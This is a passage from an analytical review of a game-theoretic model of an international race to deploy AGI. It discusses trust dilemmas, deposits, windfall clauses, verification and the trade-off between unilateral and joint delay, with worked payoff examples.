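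Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, and that nobody could collect damages after one. In the later draft, the deployer therefore posts a deposit in advance and forfeits it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This helps more than Tan recognises. The draft's formula still multiplies the liability by the probability of catastrophe, but a certain forfeit needs no such discount, so a forfeit of 400 would deter as much as a contingent liability of 2,000. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the players are sovereign states, and a body that could take such a deposit from both of them would already have solved much of the problem of cooperation.

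The other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. With D at 1,000, the follower must receive about 49 percent to bring the countries up to the planner's threshold. If the follower received half, neither country would ever want to lead, even with a perfectly safe system, because the leader alone pays the deployment cost. Tan regards some excess caution as a useful buffer, arguing that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable, but some of them, such as preventable deaths, cannot be recovered.

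### What the cancellation depends on

The follower's payoff applies only if the other country deploys. If neither deploys, there is no catastrophe and both payoffs are zero. With D at 1,000, a country that expects its rival to hold back would get −130 from deploying and 0 from holding back, so it should hold back too. If the two countries choose once and simultaneously, they face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

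How confident a country must be that its rival will wait then depends heavily on D, the size of the catastrophe. Suppose each country has an even chance of being the leader if both deploy at once. With D at 1,000, a country should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 21 percent likely to wait. With D at 10,000, a 2 percent chance is enough. A warning shot could therefore help bring about an agreement, even though it does not make following more attractive than leading.

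In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first.

But trust is harder to maintain over time. If V might one day pass 262.5, a country would deploy at that point even against a patient rival. The rival, which stands to lose 200 by coming second, would want to deploy just before that, and the same reasoning that brings investment forward in Fudenberg and Tirole's model could lower the deployment threshold to 12.5. So the suicide region may survive this objection, but Tan does not work through the argument. The thresholds come from comparing fixed payoffs at a single date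 and do not depend on the volatility of V. The paper therefore cannot show how much option value rivalry destroys, or whether enough uncertainty would make both countries wait, as it does in Weeds's patent race.

The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whichever country deploys. If a country thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, its advantage from leading rises from 70 to 170, and it rises further as D grows. Tan calls the extra 100 a saviour premium. But if the rival's system is 90 percent likely to be safe, leading is worse than following by 30, and the less careful country should let the other go first. If each country believes its own system is safer, at least one is wrong, so independent tests that both accept could remove at least one reason to race.

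*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety and produces a riskier system, so the risk depends on their behavior. When the perceived costs exceed the first-mover advantage, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

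The winner may also gain less than Tan assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophic misuse would remain possible even with a system that did what its developers intended, which limits how freely the winner could use it.

### If waiting makes the system safer

Tan assumes that a system is more likely to be safe the more time is spent on research, but compares the leader and follower at the same date, so this improvement never counts in favour of waiting. The improvement even lowers the threshold for racing, because a safer system is worth more to the winner.

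Suppose both countries agree to wait until the system is 99 percent likely to be safe, and then have an even chance of leading. With V still at 100 and D at 1,000, and ignoring discounting, each expects 34.5, compared with −130 from deploying alone today, so both should prefer the agreement. But a country that broke it at 98 percent would expect 68. The temptation to cheat is greatest when the work is nearly finished, so monitoring needs to be strongest then.

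Tan expects verification to stabilise the early stages, since a country that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. Near the end, though, a lagging country that sees its rival about to succeed might launch an unsafe system in self-defence. The model's payoffs make this less likely than it sounds. If the laggard's system is 50 percent likely to be safe and the leader's 99 percent, the laggard's payoff is −460 from launching and −10 from following. The laggard should launch only if its system is at least about 91 percent likely to be safe, or if it regards being dominated as a further loss of roughly 450, which the payoffs don't include.

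### Delaying alone and delaying together

If a country or company waits while its rivals continue, the delay may not preserve an option for anyone. With a single decision-maker, delay was worthwhile because tests could stop an unsafe system. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system first, the test results come too late. The developer that waited has lost its lead, perhaps permanently if the leader's advantage persists, and the world still faces the same risk.

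A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend 60 days on tests and still be first, so the results can affect what happens. Its option to wait lasts about as long as its lead, or less if it doesn't know how close its rivals are.

A developer that waits while its rival deploys also does some good if each deployment brings a separate danger. Suppose two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 19 percent if both developers deploy and 10 percent if one holds back. The developer that holds back still bears all the losses from its restraint, while its rival shares the benefit.

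Joint delay avoids most of these losses, but its requirements depend on the kind of dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a government can offer to wait for as long as it can verify that the other side is waiting, and neither then has a reason to break the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would deploy even if it were certain that the other was waiting, so the agreement also needs penalties or a shared prize. A waiting period in American law, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, would require American companies to wait together. It would still be a unilateral delay relative to foreign developers, and how much of the value of waiting it preserved would depend on how far behind they were.
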